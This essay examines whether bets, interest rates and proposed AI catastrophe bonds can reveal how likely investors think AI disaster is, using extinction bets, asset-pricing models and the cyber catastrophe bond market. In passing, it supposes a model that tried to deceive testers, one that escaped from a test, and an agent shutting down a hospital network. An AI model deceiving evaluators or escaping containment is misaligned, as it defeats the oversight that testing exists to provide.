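The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who fears that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second, similar bet with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and expects $500 back, adjusted for inflation, on the same date.

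The bets can reveal a probability only if the person borrowing has no better way to borrow. If Yudkowsky had no other way to borrow and valued spending equally in 2017 and 2030, he would gain from the bet only if he thought the chance of extinction by 2030 was above 50%. But most people can borrow elsewhere. Doubling in 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% above inflation. Someone who could borrow $100 at 3% above inflation would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing in either case if the world had ended. The cheaper loan is better whatever the chance of extinction, because that chance cancels out again.

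The risk that the world ends cancels out for Caplan too, because he would then lose his $100 even if he had kept it in a savings account. The terms therefore show that he prefers 5.5% to what he could earn elsewhere and trusts Yudkowsky to pay. The second bet has a much higher return, at least about 19% a year above inflation, because it has less than four years to run. Colbourn's willingness to pay so much suggests a strong belief, but it might also reflect a wish to draw attention to the danger, and $250 is too little money to tell the difference.

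Caplan thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against someone who is nearly certain of extinction by 2030, but less against someone who puts the chance at 10% over four years, or about 2.6% a year. A 2.6% annual chance of never having to repay would hardly make a loan at 8% above inflation attractive. Banks also limit how much they lend, and someone worried about extinction might rather spend money on preventing it.

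A larger market for these bets wouldn't solve the problem. A buyer would pay today and get more back later, if there was still somebody to repay it. Investors can already do this by buying long-term government bonds, with much less risk of default.

### What interest rates can show

Fear of extinction affects the safe interest rate, so one could look for signs of it there. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Rates were low, so either investors thought such AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

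The same three economists turned the argument into a paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be dead have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them rich have little reason to save either, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract money. A standard approximation, known as the Ramsey rule, adds up the reasons:

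real rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (risk aversion × yearly growth in consumption)

A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the interest rate by about one percentage point. If risk aversion is 2, an extra half a percentage point of growth would have the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, calls extinction "doom" and calls it "bliss" if AI makes everyone so rich that money no longer matters. It shows that in its model the two can't be distinguished from asset prices, because savings would be useless in both cases.

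Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the argument with inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates. For the mortality part, they reviewed existing studies of how the risk of death affects saving. Those studies are relevant, but an individual's death leaves heirs and a working economy behind, so people may respond differently to the risk of extinction.

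In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought this level showed that markets did not strongly expect growth of 30% a year any time soon, but said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

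Interest rates set only a loose limit on how likely investors think extinction is. At a real rate of 2.75%, an inflation-adjusted promise of $1 in 30 years costs about 44 cents today. If investors had no impatience and expected no growth, the whole discount could come from the fear of extinction, and they would see a 56% chance of it within 30 years. If impatience accounted for 0.75 percentage points of the rate and expected growth of 1% a year accounted for the other two, they would see no chance of extinction.

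Even 56% is not a firm maximum, because people who expect a disaster they will survive may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If investors feared both a survivable collapse and extinction, the two effects could offset each other, and rates might look normal.

Changes in interest rates have also been hard to explain. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the fall in yields would mean that the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about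 0.1 percentage points.

Taken literally, the second explanation would mean that 30 releases had lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by nearly three percentage points. That estimate would have had to start at least that high, which seems implausible. Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence against this being the only explanation. The price of ordinary government bonds changed relative to that of inflation-linked ones, which a change in the chance of extinction alone would not have caused.

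Other economists have suggested reasons why good news about AI might lower yields:

- AI might concentrate wealth among people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero.
- Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* makes this case.

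An earlier model by the same economist suggests the opposite. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that whoever is richest when AI replaces human labour will control the most AI. The resulting race for wealth could push one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, even if nobody fears extinction.

Long-term rates have risen since 2020, and some people attribute the rise to AI. A Reuters columnist suggested in May 2026 that bond markets might finally be adjusting to AI investment plans. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested this with estimates of the natural rate, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around AI releases, the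 four estimates they studied fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch describe the rest as a puzzle.

A very large change in real interest rates would be easier to interpret. If real rates rose by five percentage points within a few months, and no change in inflation or government borrowing explained it, investors would probably be expecting something extreme. Share prices might help show whether they expected extinction or rapid growth. Fear of extinction should push share prices down, while hopes of rapid growth could push them either way, since companies would earn more but investors would discount those earnings at a higher rate. Falling share prices would therefore suggest fear of extinction somewhat more than hopes of growth, but real rates can also rise while share prices fall for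 ordinary reasons, as in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation.

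## Few sponsors, few trades and unequal knowledge

A few professional investors would set the price of an AI catastrophe bond, whereas interest rates reflect the choices of everyone who saves or borrows. The price would exist only if somebody sponsored the bond, and frontier developers have good reasons to keep the risk themselves.

### Why a developer might not buy

Suppose a developer can sponsor a three-year, $100 million bond at a spread of 12%. Each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that costs the developer $100 million and makes the bond pay in full. The spread payments stop once the bond has paid.

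| Over three years | Sponsor the bond | Keep the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster (94% chance) | Costs $36 million | Costs nothing |
| Disaster (6% chance) | Costs $12 million to $36 million | Costs $100 million |
| Average cost | $35 million | $6 million |

The bond costs six times as much on average. It is worthwhile only if a dollar is worth six times as much to the developer after the disaster as before. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square of wealth, as in the stock market example, the developer would have to lose about 59% of its wealth. A loss of $100 million would be a far smaller share. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and Anthropic has agreed to a single settlement 15 times as large as this bond.

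Large companies often insure losses they could bear, partly because insurers also handle claims and advise on preventing accidents, which bond investors don't do. Sponsoring a bond might also create a legal problem for an AI developer, since it would have to tell investors how its model could cause a disaster, and victims' lawyers could later quote that description in court.

The developer might not have to pay for most of the damage from a much larger disaster. Victims would have to prove that its model caused the harm and, under ordinary negligence law, that it had been careless. Even if they won, the developer couldn't pay more than it had. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that this limit gives developers too little reason to reduce the largest risks.

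Limited liability also gives shareholders little reason to insure against disasters that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes $200 billion of damage and a court orders it to pay in full. Without a bond, the victims share $50 billion and the shareholders lose everything. With a $100 million bond that costs $12 million a year, the victims share $50.1 billion and the shareholders still lose everything, so they have paid for a bond that benefits other people. The bond is useful to shareholders mainly for losses large enough to hurt the company but too small to bankrupt it.

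In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout doubts that bankruptcy is the main problem. Based on company finances from mid-2025, the largest technology companies could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, though some startups might fail. Trout puts more weight on competition, because the managers of a startup that has to grow quickly to keep its investors probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare lawsuit. They may also fear that a serious accident would turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power in 1979, but a bond would not bring back lost customers.

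Technology companies do use catastrophe bonds for other risks. Trout notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used them for earthquake insurance in 2020. Investors have good models of earthquakes, and being near a fault line doesn't hurt a software company's reputation.

### Full collateral and cheaper insurance

A developer that did want cover might get it more cheaply from an insurer. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few large ones might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Typical cyber policies cost far less, at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, but $100 million of AI cover would still cost $6 million to $10 million a year, compared with $12 million for the bond. The estimate assumes that the government has required developers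 to buy cover, and it isn't based on firm quotes.

Full collateral also makes bonds dearer than reinsurance. Suppose ten companies each want $100 million of cover against unrelated disasters, and each disaster has a 2% yearly chance. Ten bonds would need $1 billion of collateral. A reinsurer covering all ten could hold $300 million, because the chance of more than three disasters in one year is only about 1 in 33,000. If investors want five percentage points above the safe return for tying up their money, the yearly cost of each company's cover is:

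- bond: $2 million for expected losses + $5 million for capital = $7 million
- reinsurance: $2 million for expected losses + $1.5 million for capital = $3.5 million

This difference helps explain why, according to Trout and colleagues, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The reinsurer's advantage would shrink if the ten companies all depended on the same AI model. One fault could then lead to ten claims, and the reinsurer would need close to $1 billion as well. It would be better off combining one AI contract with nine on storms and earthquakes.

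Bonds could have a role above $500 million, where Trout expects insurers to drop out. Investors have put up more than that for a familiar risk. State Farm, a US insurer, raised $1.5 billion through a single bond programme in May 2026, according to Artemis. Nobody knows whether investors would put a tenth as much into a bond on AI disasters.

### Laws that would create demand

Governments could require developers to buy cover, but whether anyone sponsored a bond would depend on the mandate's terms. Trout describes a weak mandate that would require about $100 million of cover, let insurers exclude catastrophes and accept insurance from a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. The largest developers would use their captives and so would still bear their own risk. Trout prefers a mandate that would apply only to the few most advanced developers, require at least $2 billion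 of cover for named catastrophes, bar pure captives and accept only insurers with strong credit ratings.

If five developers each needed $2 billion of cover, the $10 billion total would equal about 15% of all outstanding catastrophe bonds. At a 12% spread, each developer would pay $240 million a year. A bond sponsored directly by a developer wouldn't satisfy Trout's mandate, which requires the cover to come from an insurer. The insurer could then sponsor a bond to pass on some of the risk.

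Trout thinks that insurer would probably work best as a mutual, an insurance company owned jointly by the developers. US nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. An AI mutual could borrow its members' engineers and would return any surplus to the members. If the developers couldn't agree to form one, the government could threaten to make insurers jointly cover them at a higher premium.

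Leung and colleagues describe mutual pools that cover routine losses themselves and buy outside protection against extreme ones. A bond could supply that protection, but investors would be pricing one bond for the whole industry, so its spread would not show which developers were careful. The premium each member paid would be more informative, if the mutual published it.

A change in liability law could also create demand. Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. Nuclear operators already share liability this way, up to about $13 billion. Suppose one of five AI developers causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. The other four would owe an average of $15 billion each, so they would have a strong reason to estimate the likelihood of one another's accidents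 and insure against them. Friedman suggests they might form mutual insurers, as large US law firms have. The scheme would do little if courts rarely found the first developer liable.

As of early December 2026, none of the three main proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it was still a discussion draft, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

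### How thin the market would be

Even if every frontier developer sponsored a bond, investors would have very few to compare. Guy Carpenter's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026) reports 60 catastrophe bond deals from 58 sponsors in the first half of 2026. Artemis, which includes private deals, counts 83. If five developers each issued a three-year bond and replaced it when it matured, they would produce five deals every three years.

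Most sponsors of ordinary catastrophe bonds are known to investors. Only nine sponsors were new in the second quarter of 2026, and that was a record. Swiss Re has sponsored more than 80 bonds since 1998, according to Johansmeyer's *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance*. Investors can check how such a sponsor has described its risks and handled its claims, but they wouldn't be able to do this for the first AI bonds.

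Most of the bonds trade infrequently. Herrmann and Hibbeln recorded about seven trades per working day across the entire market. Part of their analysis uses 3,341 pairs of trades, in which a dealer bought a bond from one investor and sold it to another. The pairs cover 229 bonds, or about 15 pairs per bond. If an AI bond changed hands 15 times in three years, its price would be updated roughly once every ten weeks. The market has grown since then, but Artemis' *Bid-heavy demand, tightening cat bond spreads persisted in secondary market* also describes long quiet periods in 2025, broken by bursts of trading.

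Fund managers can accept infrequent trading. Johansmeyer interviewed twelve people at ILS managers in 2023 and found that some needed a bond to be tradable mainly because their clients insisted on it. One said that clients "need to be able to tick that 'liquid' box". A bond sold under Rule 144A meets this requirement even if nobody trades it. But an official who wanted to know how investors had reacted to last week's model release would need actual trades.

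### When the sponsor knows more than the buyer

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when one side of a market knows more than the other. Owners of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars won't accept that price and leave the market. The average car still for sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners leave.

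With AI bonds, the developer would know more about the risk, and investors could end up selling protection too cheaply. Suppose five developers have expected losses of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% a year, and each will pay up to 1.5 times its own figure for cover. Investors know the five figures but can't tell which developer has which. If they want no reward for risk, the sale goes as follows:

1. Investors ask for the average, 3%. The safest developer will pay only 1.5%, so it leaves.
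2. The average of the other four is 3.5%. The developer with an expected loss of 2% will pay only 3%, so it leaves too.
3. The average of the last three is 4%. All of them accept.

An official would see a spread of 4%, although the industry average is 3%. If investors wanted a spread of twice the expected loss, which is less than the average multiple on ordinary catastrophe bonds, all five developers would leave the market and there would be no price.

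Unequal knowledge is less of a problem for hurricane bonds than for AI bonds. A Florida insurer may know more than investors about its own customers, but it doesn't know whether a storm is coming next year. An AI developer might know that its unreleased model had tried to deceive testers, and it could sell a bond just before the release. Investors would have to consider whether the developer wanted cover at that point because it knew of a danger they didn't.

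A careful developer could try to prove its care by opening its records to investors. Once the safest developer had done so, the next safest would have a reason to follow, because investors would assume the worst about those that stayed silent. This works only if investors can check what they are told, which is hard when a developer chooses its own tests and can leave some out. A careful developer could also bear the first part of any loss itself, which would cost a careless developer more. Requiring every developer to take part would be simpler, because safe ones couldn't leave, though investors would still need good audits to charge each developer a different spread.

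### Research that doesn't pay

Investors could reduce the developer's advantage by doing their own research, but research costs money. In a 1980 paper, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, investors would earn nothing from research and nobody would do it. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough, and by enough, for investors to recover what they spend on finding the errors.

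In a small market, a fund can recover the cost of its research only if a bond is badly mispriced. Suppose a fund spends $2 million studying a developer, then buys $20 million of a $100 million bond and holds it for three years. The spread must be at least 3.3 percentage points too high for the fund to recover that cost, because an extra 3.3% on $20 million is $660,000 a year, or about $2 million over three years. If the bond were ten times as large and the fund bought the same share, an error of 0.33 points would be enough.

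One fund manager told Johansmeyer that buying $10 million of a one-year bond that paid 15% and had four months left would earn $500,000, which "would hardly cover the soft costs of the relevant analysis." GARP (2023), an association of risk professionals, reported that investors similarly wanted to see more cyber bond deals on the way before they spent time on the subject. Research on hurricanes can help a fund price dozens of bonds, while research on one AI developer might help with only one or two and go out of date when the next model appears.

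Research would pay even less if it showed that the risk was higher than other investors thought. A fund that didn't own the bond could profit from this only by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. Herrmann and Hibbeln found that the dealers who arrange most trades don't keep a stock of bonds, so this would be difficult. The fund could decline to buy, but then it would have spent $2 million and earned nothing. The price would therefore be more likely to reflect good news about a developer than bad news.

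### Small changes that nobody trades on

Dealing costs can keep new information out of a bond's price. Suppose an AI bond with two years left is worth $100, and a dealer will buy it for $99 or sell it for $101. A fund that owns the bond learns that the yearly chance of losing everything is 2.4%, not 2%. Over two years, this lowers the bond's value by about 80 cents, to $99.20. The dealer would pay only $99, so the fund keeps the bond and the price doesn't change.

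In this example, the yearly chance would have to rise from 2% to above 2.5% before a sale was worthwhile. If the bond had only six months left, the chance would have to rise above 4%. The thresholds would be lower if investors also wanted a larger load for the extra risk. Some serious dangers would lower the bond's value by far too little to justify a sale. In the earlier example of a bond with a $5 billion trigger, doubling the chance of an engineered pathogen raised the expected loss by 0.025 points, which would lower the value of a two-year bond by about five cents.

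Investors also ask for a higher spread when they expect to pay dealing costs. Herrmann and Hibbeln attribute an average of 0.98 percentage points to this, or 21% of the spread, and 1.41 points on high-risk bonds. Zhao and Yu (2019), in *Measuring the liquidity impact on catastrophe bond spreads*, used other measures and an earlier period, 2002 to 2016, and estimated 0.68 points, or about 9% of the spread. An AI bond would probably be harder to sell than most of the bonds in either study, so this part of its spread could easily be larger.

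### What an unsold bond would mean

Investors might refuse to buy an AI bond because they feared a disaster, but the history of catastrophe bonds suggests several other possible reasons. Reti and Weil would treat an unsold bond as a sign of high risk.

Demand for catastrophe bonds can change for reasons other than the risk of a disaster. In spring 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, some investors tried to sell their bonds to raise cash, although the pandemic had not made hurricanes or earthquakes more likely. Artemis' *Cat bond bid list fails to fully trade again* reports that buyers and sellers moved further apart on price and some of the bonds on offer went unsold. Investors also used to avoid wildfire bonds, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025), but now buy them at a high spread, even though the models are still less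 mature than those for wind and earthquakes. This change in demand is not good evidence that wildfires have become safer.

Further evidence could help an official choose between the explanations:

| Why the bond might not sell | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| Investors think a disaster is likely | They have studied the bond, and their own loss estimates are high |
| They suspect the developer is hiding something | They buy after an outside audit, or when the developer keeps more of the loss |
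| The bond is too small to be worth studying | Few of them read the documents, and a larger bond on the same terms sells |
| They don't understand the trigger | A bond on the same developer with a simpler trigger sells |
| They are short of money | Hurricane bonds also fail to sell that week |
| They fear losing money on technology shares at the same time | Funds that already bet against those shares are willing to buy |
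| The developer offered too little | Investors place orders at a higher spread |

The bank that arranged the sale would hold most of this evidence. A regulator that wanted to learn from a failed sale would have to see the bank's record of who looked at the bond, what they asked and what spread they wanted. Outsiders might not even hear that a developer had tried to sell a bond.

The state of the market also affects how strongly a failed sale would indicate high risk. Suppose an official initially puts the chance that the risk is very high at 20%, and expects a very risky bond to fail to sell 90% of the time. If a reasonably safe AI bond would also fail 60% of the time, because it was small and unfamiliar, a failed sale should raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If such a bond would fail 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 69%.

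The first AI bond would be much closer to the 60% case. By the tenth, with standard terms and experienced buyers, a failure to sell would be a real warning. The warning would be stronger in a market like that of early 2026, when investors routinely ordered more catastrophe bonds than sponsors were selling, according to *Catastrophe Bond Issuance Hits Record $17.3 Billion in First Half* (2026).

### What a thin market can still reveal

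A market can produce a useful price from only a few trades. If a bond traded at $100 last month and a well-informed fund now sells it at $95, everyone else learns a good deal from that one trade. The prices of thinly traded catastrophe bonds do respond to danger. Artemis' *How secondary cat bond trading volumes react to disasters* describes how the prices of exposed bonds moved as Hurricane Irene approached in 2011.

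Even a market with a handful of trades a day can follow a changing probability. The best evidence is in *Seasonality in catastrophe bonds and market‐implied catastrophe arrival frequencies*, where Herrmann and Hibbeln (2021) use the seasonal swings in spreads to work out how often investors expect hurricanes to strike.

John Seo, a founder of the fund manager Fermat, told Intelligent Insurer (2016) that changes in catastrophe bond prices could appear up to two years before similar changes in reinsurance prices, because bonds trade almost daily and reinsurers renegotiate only a few times a year. Seo has an interest in praising the market, and bond prices could predict reinsurance prices without accurately reflecting the chance of a disaster.

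In all these cases investors were reacting to public information they already knew how to interpret. Anyone can see a hurricane on a satellite image, and modelling firms can estimate what it will do to a bond. The price of an AI bond might react similarly to a public event, such as an agent shutting down a hospital network. It would be much less likely to reflect a weakness known only to a few engineers, which is the kind of information officials lack most.

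Frequent sales of new bonds could partly make up for the lack of trading. If each of five developers sold a one-year bond every year, officials would see five new prices a year, each based on orders from many investors. But each sale requires lawyers, modellers and banks, and much of their cost is the same for any size of bond. If these fixed costs came to $1.5 million per bond, they would add half a percentage point a year to the cost of a three-year, $100 million bond and 1.5 points to that of a one-year bond of the same size.

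### Could the engineers trade?

The people who know most about the risk of AI disasters work for the developers, and US law would stop many of them from trading on what they know. This weakens the argument that AI bonds would give people with private knowledge a reason to act on it.

Catastrophe bonds are securities, so the rules against insider trading apply. Broadly, these forbid people to trade on important information that isn't public if doing so breaks a duty of trust. An engineer who learned in confidence that a model had escaped from a test, and then sold the developer's bond, would probably be breaking the law, even though a special purpose vehicle issued the bond rather than the engineer's employer. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people can commit fraud by trading on information taken from someone who trusted them with it, even if the person who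 trusted them has no connection to the security's issuer.

Most engineers couldn't buy the bond, because Rule 144A generally limits buyers to institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities. A fund could trade, but if an engineer sold it a secret test result, both could be liable. The fund could lawfully hire a former engineer for general expertise, such as knowing which safety tests are easy to pass, as long as the engineer didn't reveal the former employer's secrets.

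Congress could make an exception for AI bonds, which would probably bring more information into the price. But other investors would expect to lose money whenever they traded with an insider, so they would demand a higher spread or leave the market. Engineers who planned to trade would also have a reason to delay warning their colleagues until they had done so. It would be safer to require developers to publish serious incidents and test failures promptly, so that every investor could use the information and the price would reflect it.

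## Cyber catastrophe bonds as the closest test

Even if developers published every failed test, investors would still have to work out how the results should affect a bond's price. Cyber catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after an unusually costly attack or computer failure, are the best available evidence on whether they could. As with AI disasters, people cause the losses, one fault can affect thousands of companies, and modellers have few past disasters to learn from. AI also changes the risk these bonds cover, because a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders.

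### From private deals to a $300 million bond

The London insurer Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, according to Artemis. It placed three that year, all privately. InsurTech Insights' *Beazley Successfully Wraps Up Debut 144A Cyber Catastrophe Bond Closure* puts their total at $81.5 million. Insurance Journal explains that insurers had used only private deals because investors had little data for modelling losses and wanted more control over the terms.

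AXIS Capital, a Bermuda insurer, sold the first cyber catastrophe bond under Rule 144A in November 2023. The bond, Long Walk Re, raised $75 million for two years at a spread of 9.75%, which was lower than AXIS first offered because demand was strong.

Beazley followed within weeks with its own Rule 144A series, PoleStar Re. These bonds pay when a single cyber event costs Beazley more than a set amount:

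| PoleStar Re bond | Sold | Size | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-1 | December 2023 | $140m | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| 2024-2 | May 2024 | $160m | 1.26% | 13.25% | 10.5 |
| 2024-3 | September 2024 | $210m | 0.93% | 10.5% | 11.3 |
| 2026-1, Class A | December 2025 | $140m | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| 2026-1, Class B | December 2025 | $100m | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| 2026-1, Class C | December 2025 | $60m | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

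(The expected loss for 2024-2 is inferred from the average for the first three bonds in Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*.)

The latest bond's three classes cover part of Beazley's losses in successive layers: Class C from $500 million to $600 million, Class B from $600 million to $1 billion, and Class A from $1 billion to $1.4 billion. Beazley sought $200 million and raised $300 million, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*.

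In the same quarter, the insurer Chubb sold a new kind of bond worth $150 million. It starts to pay once Chubb's total cyber losses in a calendar year pass $600 million, so many medium-sized attacks could together trigger it. Artemis reports that Chubb also offered investors a class covering single events but dropped it during the sale.

By the end of 2025 investors held $1.235 billion of Rule 144A cyber bonds, up from $785 million a year earlier, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Beazley had sponsored about two-thirds of these. At least $215 million was due to mature almost immediately, because Long Walk Re and the first PoleStar bond covered only 2024 and 2025. That left roughly $1 billion of bonds, about 1.5% of the catastrophe bond market, whose prices depended largely on one insurer's customers.

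### Did the risk fall, or did buyers get used to it?

The rating agency AM Best compared these prices in April 2026 and found that the multiples on Beazley's bonds had fallen from 10.5–11.3 in 2024 to 5.1–8.5, and the multiple on Chubb's from 6.7 to 5.4. Someone who still used the first PoleStar bond's multiple of 10.3 would have put the expected loss on Class C at about 1%, half the modelled figure, and might have concluded that cyber risk had halved.

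The modelling gives no indication that cyber attacks became rarer or milder between Beazley's first PoleStar bond and its latest. When Beazley sold the first, the estimated chance that one cyber event would cost it more than $500 million was 1.71% a year, Artemis reports. For the latest bond the estimate was 2.33%. Some of the increase probably comes from growth in Beazley's business, because an insurer with more customers will lose more in the same attack. Investors nevertheless accepted 10.5% for the layer that starts at $500 million, down from 13% two years earlier.

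Investors hadn't learned much from two years without a payout. Suppose an investor in December 2023 thought the yearly chance of a payout was equally likely to be 1.7% or 5%. Two years without a payout would happen 97% of the time if the chance was 1.7% and 90% of the time if it was 5%, so the investor should now give the lower figure a probability of only 52%. Near misses were more useful. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 cost insurers about $1 billion at most, which must have reassured anyone who had expected a worldwide computer failure to cost ten times as much.

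Abundant investor money explains more of the fall in Beazley's average multiple, which Artemis puts at 36%, from 10.71 to 6.84. The average multiple on all new catastrophe bonds fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of 2025. A 31% fall would have taken Beazley's multiple to 7.4, so the wider market could account for most of the change. The comparison is rough because some of Beazley's earlier bonds were issued up to a year before the first quarter of 2025.

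Some evidence suggests that buyers also got used to the risk. In mid-2024 spreads on most catastrophe bonds were rising, but the Swiss fund manager Plenum said every cyber bond was priced above face value. Its portfolio manager said in Artemis' *Cyber cat bond prices hold-up, showing investor demand* that the firm had bought some of them because it "felt that the spreads might include a novelty premium." A market-wide shortage or glut of money can't explain why cyber bonds moved the other way. Yet that September Beazley had to pay 10.5%, the top of its price range, for its third PoleStar bond, and the multiple was the highest of the series. Investors may have been nervous after the CrowdStrike outage, or Beazley may have had to pay more because it nearly tripled the bond's size during the sale, from $75 million to $210 million.

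Another explanation, from AM Best, is that Beazley and Chubb had spent time telling investors about their customers, models and pricing. If so, part of the old spread was compensation for the risk that the sponsors knew something investors didn't. A new sponsor would presumably have to pay that extra spread too, and AM Best warns that newcomers may get different terms.

People in the business disagree about how much of the novelty premium is left. Two executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranges the PoleStar bonds and would like more sponsors, said it had "disappeared", while two of their colleagues said in the same report that it was "steadily eroding". AM Best doubts that it has completely gone, and Artemis notes that cyber bonds still pay more than property bonds with a similar expected loss.

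The three classes of the latest PoleStar bond allow a cleaner comparison, since they share a sponsor, a hazard and a date of sale. Class C has 1.23 points more expected loss than Class A, and its spread is 3.5 points higher, or about 2.8 points of spread per point of expected loss. If that rate also held for expected losses below Class A's, a class with no expected loss would pay about 4.7%. Three prices are too few to establish a rule, but 4.7% is close to the five points that a fund might want for tying up its money. On this estimate, two-thirds of the spread on Class A, the layer for the worst disasters, does not depend on how likely those disasters are.

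### What the market's own people complain about

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people at insurers, brokers and investment firms, including Beazley, Chubb and Fermat. The report is for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the heads of insurance companies. Insurers have good reason to want outside money, because they pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% in more mature lines such as property, and ten reinsurers supply over 80% of cyber reinsurance capacity.

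Several of the obstacles in Pain's report would also make prices hard to interpret. Contracts differ in which kinds of incident they cover, over how long a period and for what damage. Two cyber bonds with the same spread may therefore cover different risks, and their average spread wouldn't measure any particular one.

Exclusions vary too, especially for war and for failures of critical infrastructure such as power grids. These events resemble the ones that people worried about AI have in mind. If a sponsor's policies exclude grid failures, investors could become much more worried about an AI-run attack on the grid without asking for a higher spread.

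Pain is fairly optimistic about modelling and expects estimates to improve as companies record more incidents and study how they unfold. This should help with ransomware and outages that resemble past ones, but less so if attackers' abilities change faster than the records build up. For example, a model fitted to the attacks of 2024 had no data on AI agents that find new flaws by themselves.

Few investors buy cyber bonds, though the number is growing, and those who do seldom trade them. Some investors hesitate because a large cyber incident could hurt many companies at once and lower the value of the investors' other holdings. The smallest deals may have only one buyer. *MembersCap launches cat bond fund* (Evans, 2026) reports that the fund manager MembersCap was the only investor in an industry loss warranty covering both natural catastrophes and cyber events. The price of that contract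 reflects one firm's view of the risk, and others can't use it unless someone publishes it.

### Better hacking tools and few new prices

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, and S&P Global Ratings called this a bellwether for cyber insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Believe the hype* (2026). Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Mythos could make losses faster, larger and more systemic. Others were calmer, including a cyber expert quoted in Waters's *Mythos fears are misplaced* (2026), who thinks AI has "moved the floor, not the ceiling."

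A new bond would have shown which view investors agreed with, but none had been issued under Rule 144A by early September. Hannover Re's cloud outage bond was a private deal from March, before the announcement.

Wider conditions in insurance and reinsurance, rather than fear of AI, seem to explain the gap. Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Evans that these conditions were holding new bonds back and that investors were still keen. AM Best had predicted modest growth because insurers could get plenty of ordinary reinsurance and their customers weren't buying much more cover. This complicates Reti and Weil's idea that a missing bond signals high risk, since the bonds were missing in 2026 partly because protection was easy to buy elsewhere.

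Baker said industry loss warranties on cyber events continued to sell. These are private contracts, so some investors were pricing cyber risk after Mythos even though the public market had no new price.

The prices of existing bonds could still have moved. Brokers send their clients regular estimates of each bond's value, known as marks, and fund managers sometimes describe these in public, as Plenum did in 2024. US dealers must also report their trades to FINRA, which oversees them, so a government could probably get the prices. But ordinary readers can't easily find out whether the PoleStar bonds fell in the week after the Mythos announcement. Prices that only subscribers and regulators can check may help a finance ministry, but they aren't the public signal that advocates of AI bonds have in mind.

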